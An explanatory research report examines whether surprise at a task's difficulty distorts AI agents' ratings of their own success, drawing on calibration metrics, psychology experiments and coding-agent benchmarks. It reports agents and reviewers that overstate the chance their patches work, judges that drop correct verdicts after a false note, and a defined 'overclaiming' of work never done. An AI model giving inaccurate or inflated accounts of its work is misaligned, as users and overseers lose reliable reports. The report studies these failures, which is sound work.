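# Does surprise at task difficulty distort an AI agent's judgment of its own success?

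## The question, and what would count as distortion

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies use agents to repair software, search the web and analyse data, and the person who set the task often learns how it went from the agent's account. Researchers therefore ask agents to rate their chance of success before, during or after the work, and compare the ratings with the actual results. An agent's earlier forecast could cause errors in its final rating. If it expected an easy task and then ran into trouble, it might rate its work too high because the forecast still influences the rating, or too low because it gives the trouble too much weight.

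Suppose an agent receives a bug report about a login page. The error message points to a single file, and the agent puts its chance of fixing the bug at 80%. Its first edit breaks something else, and three test runs fail before the fourth passes. The agent submits its patch, and when the user asks how likely it is to be correct, the agent answers 60%. Judging that answer would require knowing how often patches with a history like this work, and whether the agent would have answered differently after the same errors if it had started from 40%.

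*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar job, a small repair to an authentication service. Separate agents, built on the same model as the one writing the patch, estimated its chance of success. The forecast was 72%, the estimate partway through was 78%, and the reviewer of the finished patch gave 92%. The patch failed. The raters mentioned no real trouble along the way in their comments, so the case shows overconfidence but doesn't show that a forecast contributed to it.

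### Terms

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's reasoning, actions and tool results on one task. A self-assessment is the agent's statement of how likely it is to succeed, or how well it has done. Most of the research uses verbalized confidence, which is a self-assessment the agent gives in words or as a number, rather than one researchers derive from the model's token probabilities or internal activations. Overclaiming is a different fault, in which the agent's final report states or implies that it did work that, according to the trajectory, it never did.

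Expected difficulty is how hard the agent judges a task to be before working on it. The agent can express this as a chance of success or as a time. *AgentTime* (2026) has agents forecast how many minutes a task will take them and compares the forecast with a separate run that has no time limit. Encountered difficulty is how hard the task proves to be for that agent. Possible measures are errors, steps, changes of plan and the failure rate over repeated attempts, and these may disagree. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) points out that a task may appear hard because it exceeds the agent's abilities or because the environment makes it impossible to solve.

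In this report, surprise means the gap, in either direction, between expected and encountered difficulty. The term implies nothing about what a model feels. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* measures surprise from an evaluator's side, as the residual between a task's observed difficulty and the difficulty predicted before any attempt, and uses large residuals to find tasks that deserve a closer look. The same calculation works with the agent's own forecast.

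A forecast could also affect the final rating simply by being part of the agent's input. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for agents in simulated homes, in which the same agent forecasts which requirements it will satisfy, reports on progress at each step and reviews the result at the end. Its earlier reports, including its previous estimates, stay in the history it reads when it makes the final rating.

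### Measuring a self-assessment

Overconfidence is the average stated chance of success minus the actual success rate. Reviewers built on GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, estimated that patches had an average 73% chance of working, but 35% worked, so the reviewers were overconfident by nearly 40 percentage points.

An agent is well calibrated if its stated chances of success match how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds at 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the mean rating and the success rate across bins of ratings, commonly ten of equal width, with each bin weighted by the number of ratings in it. The Brier score is the average of (c − Y)² over individual ratings, where c is the stated chance and Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better for both.

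Discrimination is how well the ratings rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.0.

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, meaning telling its successes from its failures, or the reverse. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks and solve four. Agent A gives every attempt a 40% chance of success, which matches its success rate but doesn't separate successes from failures. Agent B gives its four successes 95% and its six failures 85%, which separates them but is far too high overall.

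| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Overconfidence | 0 | 0.49 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.53 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help a user decide which patches to check. Agent B is extremely overconfident, but a user who checked every patch it rated below 90% would catch every failure. The Brier score combines these two qualities in one number. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) separates them with a standard decomposition, in which the score equals calibration error, minus resolution (how far the ratings separate successes from failures), plus a term for how mixed the outcomes are. That last term is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for both agents. Agent A has zero calibration error and zero resolution. Agent B has a calibration error of 0.43 and a resolution of 0.24, the highest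 possible for these outcomes.

Bad calibration is much easier to fix than poor discrimination between good and bad patches. Kaddour and colleagues rescaled the GPT reviewers' ratings by fitting a curve to outcomes (a method called Platt scaling). This brought the ratings close to actual outcomes on average, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But the rescaling keeps the ratings in the same order, so the AUROC stayed at a poor 0.58 and the ratings were no better at identifying bad patches.

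### A formula for the effect of surprise

A small formula helps to keep the possibilities apart. It is an illustration devised for this purpose, not a model that anyone has fitted to agents:

c = p + b + w(E − p)

Here c is the chance of success that the agent states at the end, E is its earlier forecast, and p is the chance of success justified by all the evidence in the trajectory. The term b is general optimism, which raises every rating by the same amount. The weight w measures how much the gap between forecast and experience affects the rating.

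Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, defines p as the probability that the episode ends in success given the history so far, and trains agents with a reward of 1 − (c − Y)². Averaged over outcomes, that reward equals 1 − Var(Y) − (c − p)², with the variance taken given the history. When the agent gives its rating c, it can affect only the last term, so p is the target. Any higher or lower rating reduces the average reward.

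For the login bug, E = 0.80. Suppose the history warrants p = 0.40, and b = 0. If w = 0, the agent states 0.40, and surprise has no effect. If w = 0.5, it states 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.60, which is too high. This is pull toward expectation, where the rating stays too close to the forecast. If w = −0.25, the agent states 0.40 − 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.30, which is too low. This is overreaction, where the rating moves away from the forecast and past the warranted value.

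If the agent instead expected a hard job (E = 0.40) and met an easy one (p = 0.80), both errors change sign. With w = 0.5 the agent again states 0.60, which is now too low. With w = −0.25 it states 0.90, which is now too high. Distortion from surprise can therefore produce either overconfidence or underconfidence, and it may not show up in a measure of either. If an agent with w = 0.5 does both jobs, its average rating and the average warranted chance are both 0.60, so its overconfidence averages zero. Yet it has given the same rating to a job with a 40% chance of success and one with an 80% chance, so its ratings don't discriminate between them at all.

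The formula is crude. Nothing in it keeps c between 0 and 1, and w could well differ between good and bad surprises.

### Trouble is evidence

An agent can be right to lose confidence after an obstacle. Take 100 jobs like the login bug, and assume the 80% forecast is sound, so that 80 end in a working patch and 20 do not. Suppose three failed test runs in a row occur in 10% of the attempts that eventually succeed and in 60% of those that eventually fail. Then 20 attempts include three such failures, and 8 of those 20 succeed, so an agent that sees them should lower its forecast from 80% to 40%.

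Signs of trouble help predict failure, at least on questions that a model answers in one go. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had 12 models complete 38 kinds of task and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other scales, including effort. Higher reported effort predicted failure, and in most settings it did so at least as well as confidence ratings. A model that ignored signs of struggle would therefore rate its own success less accurately.

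The forecast is evidence too. Among 100 jobs with a sound forecast of 40%, 4 of the 40 successes and 36 of the 60 failures include the three failed runs, so the warranted chance of success after those runs is 4 in 40, or 10%. The same three failed runs can therefore justify a rating of 40% after one sound forecast and 10% after another. An agent that takes its forecast into account makes a mistake only if it gives the forecast more or less weight than its information warrants, and w measures only that excess or shortfall.

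### Why ordinary records cannot separate the causes

Even a dataset of thousands of trajectories, each with a forecast, a final rating and an outcome, would mostly not be enough to determine w.

The first confound is general optimism, which can inflate ratings as much as surprise does. If a benchmark is hard enough that every task turns out about 40 points worse than forecast, ratings will be 20 points too high on every task either when w = 0.5 and there is no optimism, or when b = 0.20 and surprise has no effect.

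Difficulty itself is a worse problem. Suppose an agent forecasts 80% for everything and has w = 0.5, so its final ratings follow the line c = 0.40 + 0.5p. A second agent makes no forecast but responds too weakly to evidence, and its ratings follow the same line. Both are 30 points overconfident on tasks with p = 0.20 and 5 points underconfident on tasks with p = 0.90. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that if confidence falls less than accuracy as tasks get harder, overconfidence must grow, a pattern called the hard-easy effect. We would therefore expect agents to overrate themselves most on the hardest tasks even if surprise played no role.

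Also, nobody observes p. An attempt either succeeds or fails, and repeating the task gives its average success rate, not the chance of success warranted by one particular trajectory. Hathidara notes that a confidence rating can rank attempts correctly because the task is easy, because the attempt is going well, or because the episode is near its end. The last effect can be large. In three text-based environments (household chores, adventure games and online shopping), a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86.

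Hathidara controls for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. But every attempt at a task starts from the same description, so the forecasts barely differ, and the comparison removes most of the variation needed to study surprise.

Yang and colleagues make tasks unexpectedly harder in simulated homes, where actions sometimes fail and objects sometimes move after the agent has given its forecast. This tests whether the agent's ratings keep up with events, but it changes p and leaves E unchanged. The formula can be rewritten as c = b + (1 − w)p + wE. If p falls by 0.40 and the rating falls by only 0.20, the forecast may be keeping the rating high, or the agent may have failed to notice what happened. Distinguishing between these explanations requires changing E.

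### What a clean test needs

The test is to give two groups of attempts the same task but different expectations, assigned at random. Since p and b are the same in both groups, they cancel, and the difference in final ratings equals w times the difference in forecasts. We can therefore calculate w without knowing p. For example, if forecasts of 80% and 40% lead to ratings of 60% and 40% for identical work, w is 0.5.

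Economists have run a similar test on people. In *Reference Dependence and Attribution Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2023) paid 866 participants to listen to book reviews and sort them into positive and negative. One version of the job had an irritating noise over the audio. Some participants knew from the start which version they would do, some flipped a digital coin for it, and some had a 99% chance of one version. Everyone did eight rounds, and at least eight hours later stated how many more they would do for a given payment. At the highest payment, people who got the quiet version by coin flip were willing to do 20% more than people who had known they would get it. For the noisy version, the coin-flip group was willing to do 25% less than those who had known.

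The task was the same, but judgments of it moved away from the expectation, which corresponds to a negative w. The model behind the experiment has the same form as the formula above, in which people recall an outcome as its true value plus an error proportional to the gap between the outcome and what they expected. The 99% group was a useful comparison because its instructions differed from the coin-flip group's only in the odds, so participants could not have inferred anything else from the wording.

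The measure, however, was willingness to work, not an estimate of success. In *How chronic self-views influence (and potentially mislead) estimates of performance*, Ehrlinger and Dunning (2003) altered people's general views of their own ability and found that their estimates of how they had performed changed independently of how they had actually performed. Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch regard it as an open question when people contrast an experience with their expectations and when they assimilate it to those expectations.

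An experimenter can vary an agent's expectation without changing its work by replaying a finished run. The experimenter takes one trajectory, replaces the forecast of success at its start with a higher or lower one, leaves every later step and the final patch unchanged, and asks the same model for a final rating. Attaching a note that calls the task easy or hard before the agent starts gives less control, because an agent that expects an easy job may run fewer tests. It would help to draw both forecasts from the model's own repeated answers, so that neither is foreign to it, and to avoid trajectories in which later reasoning refers to the original forecast. The swap must also carry no information about the task, because if a high forecast reflects a better reading of the task, a higher final rating is reasonable.

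An experiment also needs a neutral control text of similar length and tone, because small changes in context shift self-reports by themselves. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed the same partial reasoning in different contexts and got different confidence scores. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), a tool description that promised relief changed models' ratings of how aversive their situation was during tool use, although the state of the task stayed the same. Without the control, an experimenter could mistake such a shift for an effect of expectation.

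As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a test on an agent, varying the agent's own forecast while holding the task fixed. The closest study, *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), tested models that judged other agents' trajectories and had tools to check the results. It left each trajectory unchanged but added a false note saying that a domain expert had already found the requirements met or unmet. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without it. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as a meaningless note of equal length, so the claim mattered rather than the mere presence of extra text.

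Deferring to an expert can be reasonable, but in 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges in the study, the judge had checked the work, reached the right conclusion and then dropped it. The bigger problem with applying the result to surprise is that the note was about the outcome, not the difficulty, and the judge had not done the work. Placement may also matter, since the note had roughly half the effect when it appeared among the agent's own earlier turns, where an agent's forecast would appear.

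Training can also shift a model's expectations. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written as if by someone who believed themselves incapable. On factual questions they could answer correctly, these models were about three to six times as likely to reply "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief. A lower view of its own ability can evidently lead a model to withhold an answer it knows. But the models answered single questions and did not rate their work afterwards, and this kind of training changes far more about a model than its forecast for one task.

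## People and chat models on tests harder or easier than expected

Psychologists compared people's expectations with their later judgments of their own performance long before anyone ran similar tests on language models. They often used quizzes, because a quiz has an undisputed score and people can estimate it before seeing the questions, then again after answering them but before seeing the correct answers.

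Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, gave 82 students 18 trivia quizzes of ten questions each. The quizzes covered six topics, with an easy, a medium and a hard quiz on each, and the students didn't know how hard the next one would be. Before each quiz, they assigned a probability to each of the eleven possible scores. They did so again after answering, but before seeing the correct answers, and a payment rule rewarded honest probabilities. The average forecast was 5.36 out of 10.

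| | Easy quizzes | Medium quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 8.86 | 5.92 | 0.71 |
| Estimate after the quiz | 8.64 | 5.93 | 1.50 |
| Error | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.79 |

The students noticed most of the difference in difficulty. They estimated their scores at about twice the real ones on hard quizzes and slightly underestimated them on easy quizzes. Although they learned their real score after every round, their errors did not steadily decline over the 18 rounds.

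### Why a careful estimator makes the same errors

Suppose a student expects a score of m, and true scores vary around m with variance v. After the quiz the student has an impression s of how it went, which equals the true score x plus a random error with mean zero and variance u. The student combines the two:

estimate = αm + (1 − α)s

Here α is the weight on the forecast. The estimate misses the true score by α(m − x) + (1 − α)(s − x). The two parts are independent, so the average squared miss is α²v + (1 − α)²u, which is smallest when

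α = u / (v + u)

The vaguer the impression, the more weight the forecast deserves. (Moore and Healy's article prints a larger weight, u plus the variance between individuals over the same total, but that is the right weight for estimating the quiz's average score. For one's own score the weight must fall to zero when the impression is perfect, as their text also requires.)

If m = 5, v = 9 and u = 1, then α = 0.1. On hard quizzes with a true score of 1, the student's estimates average 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. On easy quizzes with a true score of 9, they average 8.6. A student who trusted the impression alone would be right on average in both cases, but would have a larger average squared error over all quizzes, 1.0 instead of 0.9.

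The best available estimates are too high on hard quizzes and too low on easy ones. The errors appear because the researcher sorts the quizzes by true score, which the student doesn't know. If we instead group all the quizzes on which the student estimated a score of 1.4, their average true score is 1.4.

This makes pull toward expectation harder to diagnose. In the formula c = p + b + w(E − p), the warranted rating p already takes into account any evidence the forecast provides. The student in the example therefore has w = 0 but still overestimates after every unexpectedly hard quiz. An agent that does the same may be making good use of limited evidence.

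Several details of the data fit this account. In a regression, students' estimates rose only slightly with their forecasts, by 0.08 points per point, and much more with their actual scores, by 0.86 points per point. Students with vaguer impressions should also lean more on their forecasts, and they apparently did. Students who considered a wider range of scores plausible overestimated more on hard quizzes (a correlation of 0.47) and underestimated more on easy ones (0.45).

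The fit isn't perfect, because the estimates moved 17% of the way from the true score to the forecast on hard quizzes but only 6% on easy ones. Moore and Healy suggest that people have better information about their performance on easy questions. Most people can tell whether they have correctly named the capital of the United States, but fewer can do so for the best-selling album of all time.

The limits of the scale also matter, since someone who scored 0 can err only by overestimating. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that psychologists interpreting the hard-easy effect had paid too little attention to these limits and to regression effects. They also pointed out that because overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, it tends to fall as accuracy rises, whatever people are thinking.

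These data can't show whether 0.08 is the right weight to put on the forecast, because nobody observes the impression s. The students also chose their own forecasts. A student with a high opinion of their trivia knowledge might both forecast a higher score and judge doubtful answers more generously, and the regression would then overstate the forecast's effect.

### Surprising ease and surprising effort

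Memory research offers a reason to expect the opposite error. In an experiment by Whittlesea and Williams, people had to recognise items they had seen before. According to the thesis *Fluency-based production and memorability-based reduction of false alarms in recognition memory*, they falsely recognised easy-to-read invented words such as HENSION more often than real words such as CURTAIN or awkward invented words such as STOFWUS.

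Ease alone can't explain this, because CURTAIN is easy to read too. Whittlesea and Williams (2001), in *The discrepancy-attribution hypothesis*, propose that people continually compare how smoothly their thinking is going with how smoothly they expected it to go, and look for a cause when the two differ. A reader expects some trouble with a meaningless string, so when it reads easily, they attribute the ease to having seen it before. They expect CURTAIN to be easy, so they don't look for a cause.

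Applied to self-assessment, the hypothesis predicts that people will overreact. Someone who expects an easy test and then struggles would attribute the extra struggle to doing badly and underestimate their score, while someone who expects a hard test and finds it manageable would overestimate theirs. Moore and Healy's students made the opposite errors.

The prediction depends on what people blame for the difficulty. A test-taker who thinks "these questions are absurdly obscure" has explained the struggle without inferring more about their score than it warrants. Whittlesea and Williams found that people don't perceive discrepancies automatically, and that their attitude toward their own processing matters. Context also matters. In *Discrepancy attribution depends on retrieval context* (2025), people correctly recognized more rare words than common words when the two were mixed in random order,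 but they also made more of one kind of false recognition with rare words. These differences disappeared when rare and common words came in separate blocks, presumably because people then adjusted their expectations.

The idea also may not extend to confidence. In two experiments in *Everything's Relative?* (2015), making material easier to process raised people's certainty whether or not they had harder material to compare it with. Only their liking depended on the comparison. If certainty follows ease itself, a hard test should lower confidence by about the same amount whether or not people expected it to be hard. *The role of revelation in the revelation effect in episodic recognition* (2026), on a related memory illusion, accepts that people misattribute something but doubts that it is surprising ease.

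Unlike these experiments, Moore and Healy's asked people to estimate a test score. On average, the estimates erred toward the forecast, so any overreaction in the quizzes was too weak to show in the averages.

### Models that guess lifespans

Language models show the hard-easy effect too, even with no earlier forecast that could cause it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* introduces LifeEval, a test in which a model guesses the age at which an American will die, given the person's sex and current age. The model also states the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider window makes the task easier without changing the question. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the actual chance for any guess, so luck plays no part in the scoring.

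Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 stated an average confidence of 34.2% in the one-year window, where the true chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% in the twenty-year window, where the true chance was 92.0%. The models were less confident in the harder one-year window, but by much less than they should have been.

The effect varied greatly between models. The researchers measured it as the slope of overconfidence against difficulty, where difficulty is one minus the best possible guess's chance of being right. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as much as difficulty rises, and a slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes. Five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.168, and six ordinary chat models averaged 0.732. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model from Anthropic, had a slope of 0.996. Its average confidence was about 80% on a test where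 the best possible guesses would be right 57% of the time.

Reasoning may not explain all of the difference. Some models had evidently memorized the life tables in training, and a model that can reproduce the tables can work out the right confidence. The researchers used another model to look for signs of this, and it found strong evidence in more than 70% of answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models with the smallest slopes. Removing every suspicious answer barely changed the average slopes, which were then 0.197 for reasoning models and 0.728 for chat models. But this left only 35 to 45 answers each for three of the five reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is a better test case, because almost none of its answers clearly drew on the tables. Its slope on the remaining 692 answers was 0.177, compared with 0.598 for GPT-4o, a chat model whose answers also rarely showed clear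 use of the tables.

A task that is hard for one model can be easy for another, and the models' stated confidence may not reflect the difference. On 86 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, GPT-4o got 36% right with an average confidence of 86%. The reasoning model o3, also from OpenAI, got 97% right with an average confidence of 82%.

The study explains the effect much as Moore and Healy explain theirs, by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy. Surprise can't be the cause on LifeEval, because the prompt states the width of the window before the model rates its confidence, so the model has no earlier expectation to revise.

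### Forecasts and look-back estimates

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) collected forecasts from both people and chatbots in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*. In one of their tests, participants guessed what 20 quick sketches by an amateur artist were meant to show. They first practised on five sketches and learned the correct answers, then forecast how many of the 20 they would get right. After guessing the 20 without feedback, they estimated how many they had got right.

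Two later tests followed the same plan with two-option questions. One had 22 trivia questions whose answers were hard to look up, and the other had 30 questions about an unnamed university. The human groups had 164, 110 and 110 members. Each chatbot took the sketch test 30 times and the other two 100 times each.

| Test | Participant | Forecast | Score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
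| Sketches (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| University (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
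| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

On the sketches and the university questions, people's later estimates fell between their forecasts and their actual scores, as the averaging account predicts. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Cash told Bittel that people typically do this. For example, someone might expect 18 right answers, get 15, and afterwards guess 16.

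The trivia test doesn't follow that pattern. People forecast a score of 11.15, scored 11.52 and then estimated that they had scored 9.69, below the 11 expected from random guessing. No weighted average of the forecast and an unbiased impression could be that low. One question asked whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players had hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season. People probably took the feeling of not knowing as a sign that they had answered wrongly, although a guess between two options is right half the time. Discrepancy attribution predicts an error in this direction, but Cash and colleagues didn't ask whether the questions felt harder than people had expected.

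In seven of the ten chatbot rows, the estimate afterwards is higher than both the forecast and the score, which fits neither pattern. The most extreme case is Gemini's sketches, where it predicted about 10 correct answers, got fewer than 1, and then estimated more than 14.

As shares of 20, those figures are a forecast of 0.50, a score of 0.05 and a later estimate of 0.72. If the evidence warranted an estimate equal to the score, pull toward expectation would put the estimate between 0.05 and 0.50, and overreaction would put it below 0.05. Without general optimism, w would have to be about 1.5 to produce 0.72, meaning that a bad experience pushed the estimate above the forecast. General optimism, the term b, could produce 0.72, but it would have to add 22 percentage points even if Gemini had otherwise repeated its forecast.

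However, nobody told Gemini which of its 20 guesses were wrong, so its score is a poor measure of the evidence it had. If the guesses looked plausible to Gemini, the round would have seemed to go better than expected, and averaging its forecast of 10 with a false impression of, say, 18 would give about 14. In that case, Gemini failed to notice its wrong guesses, so it had no bad surprise to misjudge. Its ratings of individual sketches did partly separate correct guesses from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.74), but that figure is based on only about 28 correct guesses among 600.

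ChatGPT's results on the sketches separate the causes better. Its forecast was less than one sketch away from its score, so there was almost no surprise, and w could hardly affect the result. Yet its estimate afterwards was 3.6 sketches too high. Something about completing the task other than the gap between forecast and experience raised the estimate.

Cash and colleagues suggest that people can use the feel of a task, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that chatbots lack such cues. The claim about chatbots may be too strong, because Claude Haiku's estimates moved from the forecast toward the score in both of its tests, as did Claude Sonnet's on the trivia questions. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that models' ratings of their own effort helped predict failure. Repeated runs of one chatbot tend to be similar, so 100 runs provide less information than 100 people would.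 All these models are also now well over a year old.

### Confidence before and after a single answer

More recent models do somewhat better when they rate one answer at a time. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models to estimate their chance of solving a problem, had them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be correct. The problems tested factual recall, logic and mathematics. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five smaller open models.

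Answering the questions improved discrimination in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and subject and reduced calibration error in 19. The AUROC usually rose by only 0.01 to 0.08, often no more than the variation between repeated runs. The largest gain was for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.50 before it solved the problems, no better than guessing, and 0.79 afterwards. In logic, the same model's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70.

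The levels of overconfidence are harder to interpret than the changes from before to after answering. Kale selected the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of a sample. A strong model that normally solves 95% of school mathematics problems, and states 95% confidence, would look at least 30 points overconfident on such a sample. In effect, the selection makes the problems harder than they appear. The before-and-after comparison is fairer because both ratings concern the same questions.

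Answering also leaves information inside a model that its stated confidence doesn't fully express. For the open models, Kale trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from internal activations whether an answer was right. The probes predicted this better than the models' own ratings did, and they did better with activations from after the answer than from before it. On logic problems, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.72 after. Kale then trained a third predictor to imitate the later probe using only the earlier activations, and it reached 0.70. So a good part of what the later probe detected was already predictable from the question.

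These results seem to conflict with those of Cash and colleagues, whose chatbots often became less accurate after the task. The models in the two studies are a generation or more apart, and they made different kinds of judgments. Kale's models rated each answer just after producing it, while the chatbots estimated a total over 20 or more items. Another difference, relevant to surprise, is that Kale's models were shown the question and the answer for the second rating, but not their first rating. The gain therefore reflects what an answer adds when the model can't see its own forecast, and the experiment didn't test whether seeing that forecast would have held the second rating back.

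### What single questions leave out

In all these tests, finding a task difficult is almost the same as failing it. Moore and Healy's hard quizzes were those with low scores, and LifeEval defines difficulty by the chance of being wrong. An agent repairing software can find the task much harder than it expected and still succeed, because it can read an error message and try again. Only tasks that allow this kind of recovery can show whether an agent's rating of its own success depends on the difficulty it met or on the actual result.

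Agents also get feedback that quiz-takers lack. In the averaging formula, the forecast gets less weight when the impression is more precise. If u in the earlier example falls from 1 to 0.1, the best weight on the forecast falls from 10% to about 1%. A coding agent that has just seen three reliable tests fail therefore has much less reason to stay near its forecast than a student with a vague feeling about a trivia quiz. But this depends on the feedback being sound. An agent that writes its own tests may pass all of them with a patch that doesn't work, which leaves it in much the same position as Gemini with its sketches.

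Kale's study excludes tool use, long-term planning and interactive work by agents. A forecast also has little chance to change the work or remain visible during it when the task is a single question, but it can do both on an agent's longer tasks.

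## Coding agents asked for their odds before, during and after the work

An agent repairing software has many chances to find that the job is harder than it looked, and tests can show whether the result works. Kaddour and colleagues used 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of repairs and additions to real code repositories. The tasks are fairly large, averaging 107 changed lines across about four files. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Google's Gemini 3 Pro 22%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

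The raters were separate agents built on the same model as the agent that wrote the patch. The forecaster got the task and the repository, which it could search but not run or change. Mid-run raters got the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the run's steps. The reviewer at the end got the task, the patch and the patched repository, but not the record of the run. No rater saw an earlier rating.

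| Average stated chance of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the work | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| At 25% of the run | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| At 50% of the run | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| At 75% of the run | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Review of the finished patch | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Review with instructions to find bugs | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
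| Actual success rate | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Nearly all the average estimates are too high. Across all models and methods, raters put the chance of success at 70% or more in 62% of their ratings of failures, but below 30% in only 11% of their ratings of successes.

### Doubt that grows in good and bad runs alike

Confidence fell during the run for all three models, falling in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's. It rose again when a reviewer saw the finished patch. Kaddour and colleagues call the drop "cold feet" and describe the doubt as uninformative, because average confidence in successful and failed runs never differed by more than 5 percentage points.

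The average warranted chance of success can't change between checkpoints, which helps to show how much of the fall was an error. Among runs where the warranted chance p is 30%, 30% succeed, so the average of p over all runs must equal the overall success rate at every checkpoint. Good signs raise p in some runs, and bad signs lower it in others by enough to keep the average the same. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey use the same definition of p in *Evaluator Failure Modes in Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, and warn that an agent's successive ratings can look acceptable on the AUROC and the ECE while being badly scaled as probabilities.

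Claude's average rating should have been about 27% at every stage. The fall from 58% to 37% brought it closer to that level, as did the first half of the fall from 37% to 17%, but the last 10 points went too far. With 100 tasks, the success rate has a standard error of about 4 points from chance alone, so the overshoot is probably real but isn't large. The average ratings for GPT and Gemini never fell below their success rates. GPT's falling ratings reduced its ECE from 0.32 to 0.19, but its AUROC stayed at 0.53, so its raters became less optimistic without getting better at telling good runs from bad ones.

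The description of the doubt as uninformative only partly fits Gemini. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 between the first and second checkpoints, but how far its estimate of success fell in a given run wasn't significantly related to the outcome.

Claude's ratings fell by 46 points in successful runs and by 38 in failed ones, a weak but statistically significant relationship (p = 0.04). Since the two groups were never more than 5 points apart, successful runs must have started 3 to 5 points above failed runs and ended 3 to 5 points below them. Part of the larger drop in successful runs may be arithmetic, because a rating that starts higher has further to fall. But the AUROC also fell over the same period, from 0.62 to 0.52, so Claude's raters clearly lost what little ability they had to tell successful runs from failed ones.

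The raters may have overreacted to visible struggle, because their instructions told them to consider whether the approach was sound, whether the agent had found the root cause, and whether there were signs of confusion. A rater looking for confusion in a long debugging session will usually find some. But if struggle were driving the ratings, confidence should have held steady in runs that went smoothly, and it fell in at least 24 of the 27 runs that succeeded. If the raters did overreact to struggle, confidence should also have fallen furthest in the runs with the most errors, but Kaddour and colleagues don't report whether it did.

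It also matters how well early trouble predicts the outcome. Two large studies controlled for difficulty as Hathidara does, by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 coding runs. After the first 20,000 tokens of a run, its trained monitor had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. By that point, agents had run tests in 88% of the runs in the main collection and edited code in 33%. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) found the same for a large Qwen coding model through the first twenty turns. For weaker Llama models, the AUROC rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty.

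So for a capable coding agent, early trouble in a run may be almost worthless as evidence, and a rater that lowers its estimate because of it would be overreacting. But these predictors use only the early part of a run, and Claude's confidence was lowest late in the run, where the evidence is usually better. The percentage checkpoints are also a complication because, as Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point out, nobody can locate the 75% mark while an agent is still working. It depends on the run's final length, and may come after fifteen steps in one run and sixty in another.

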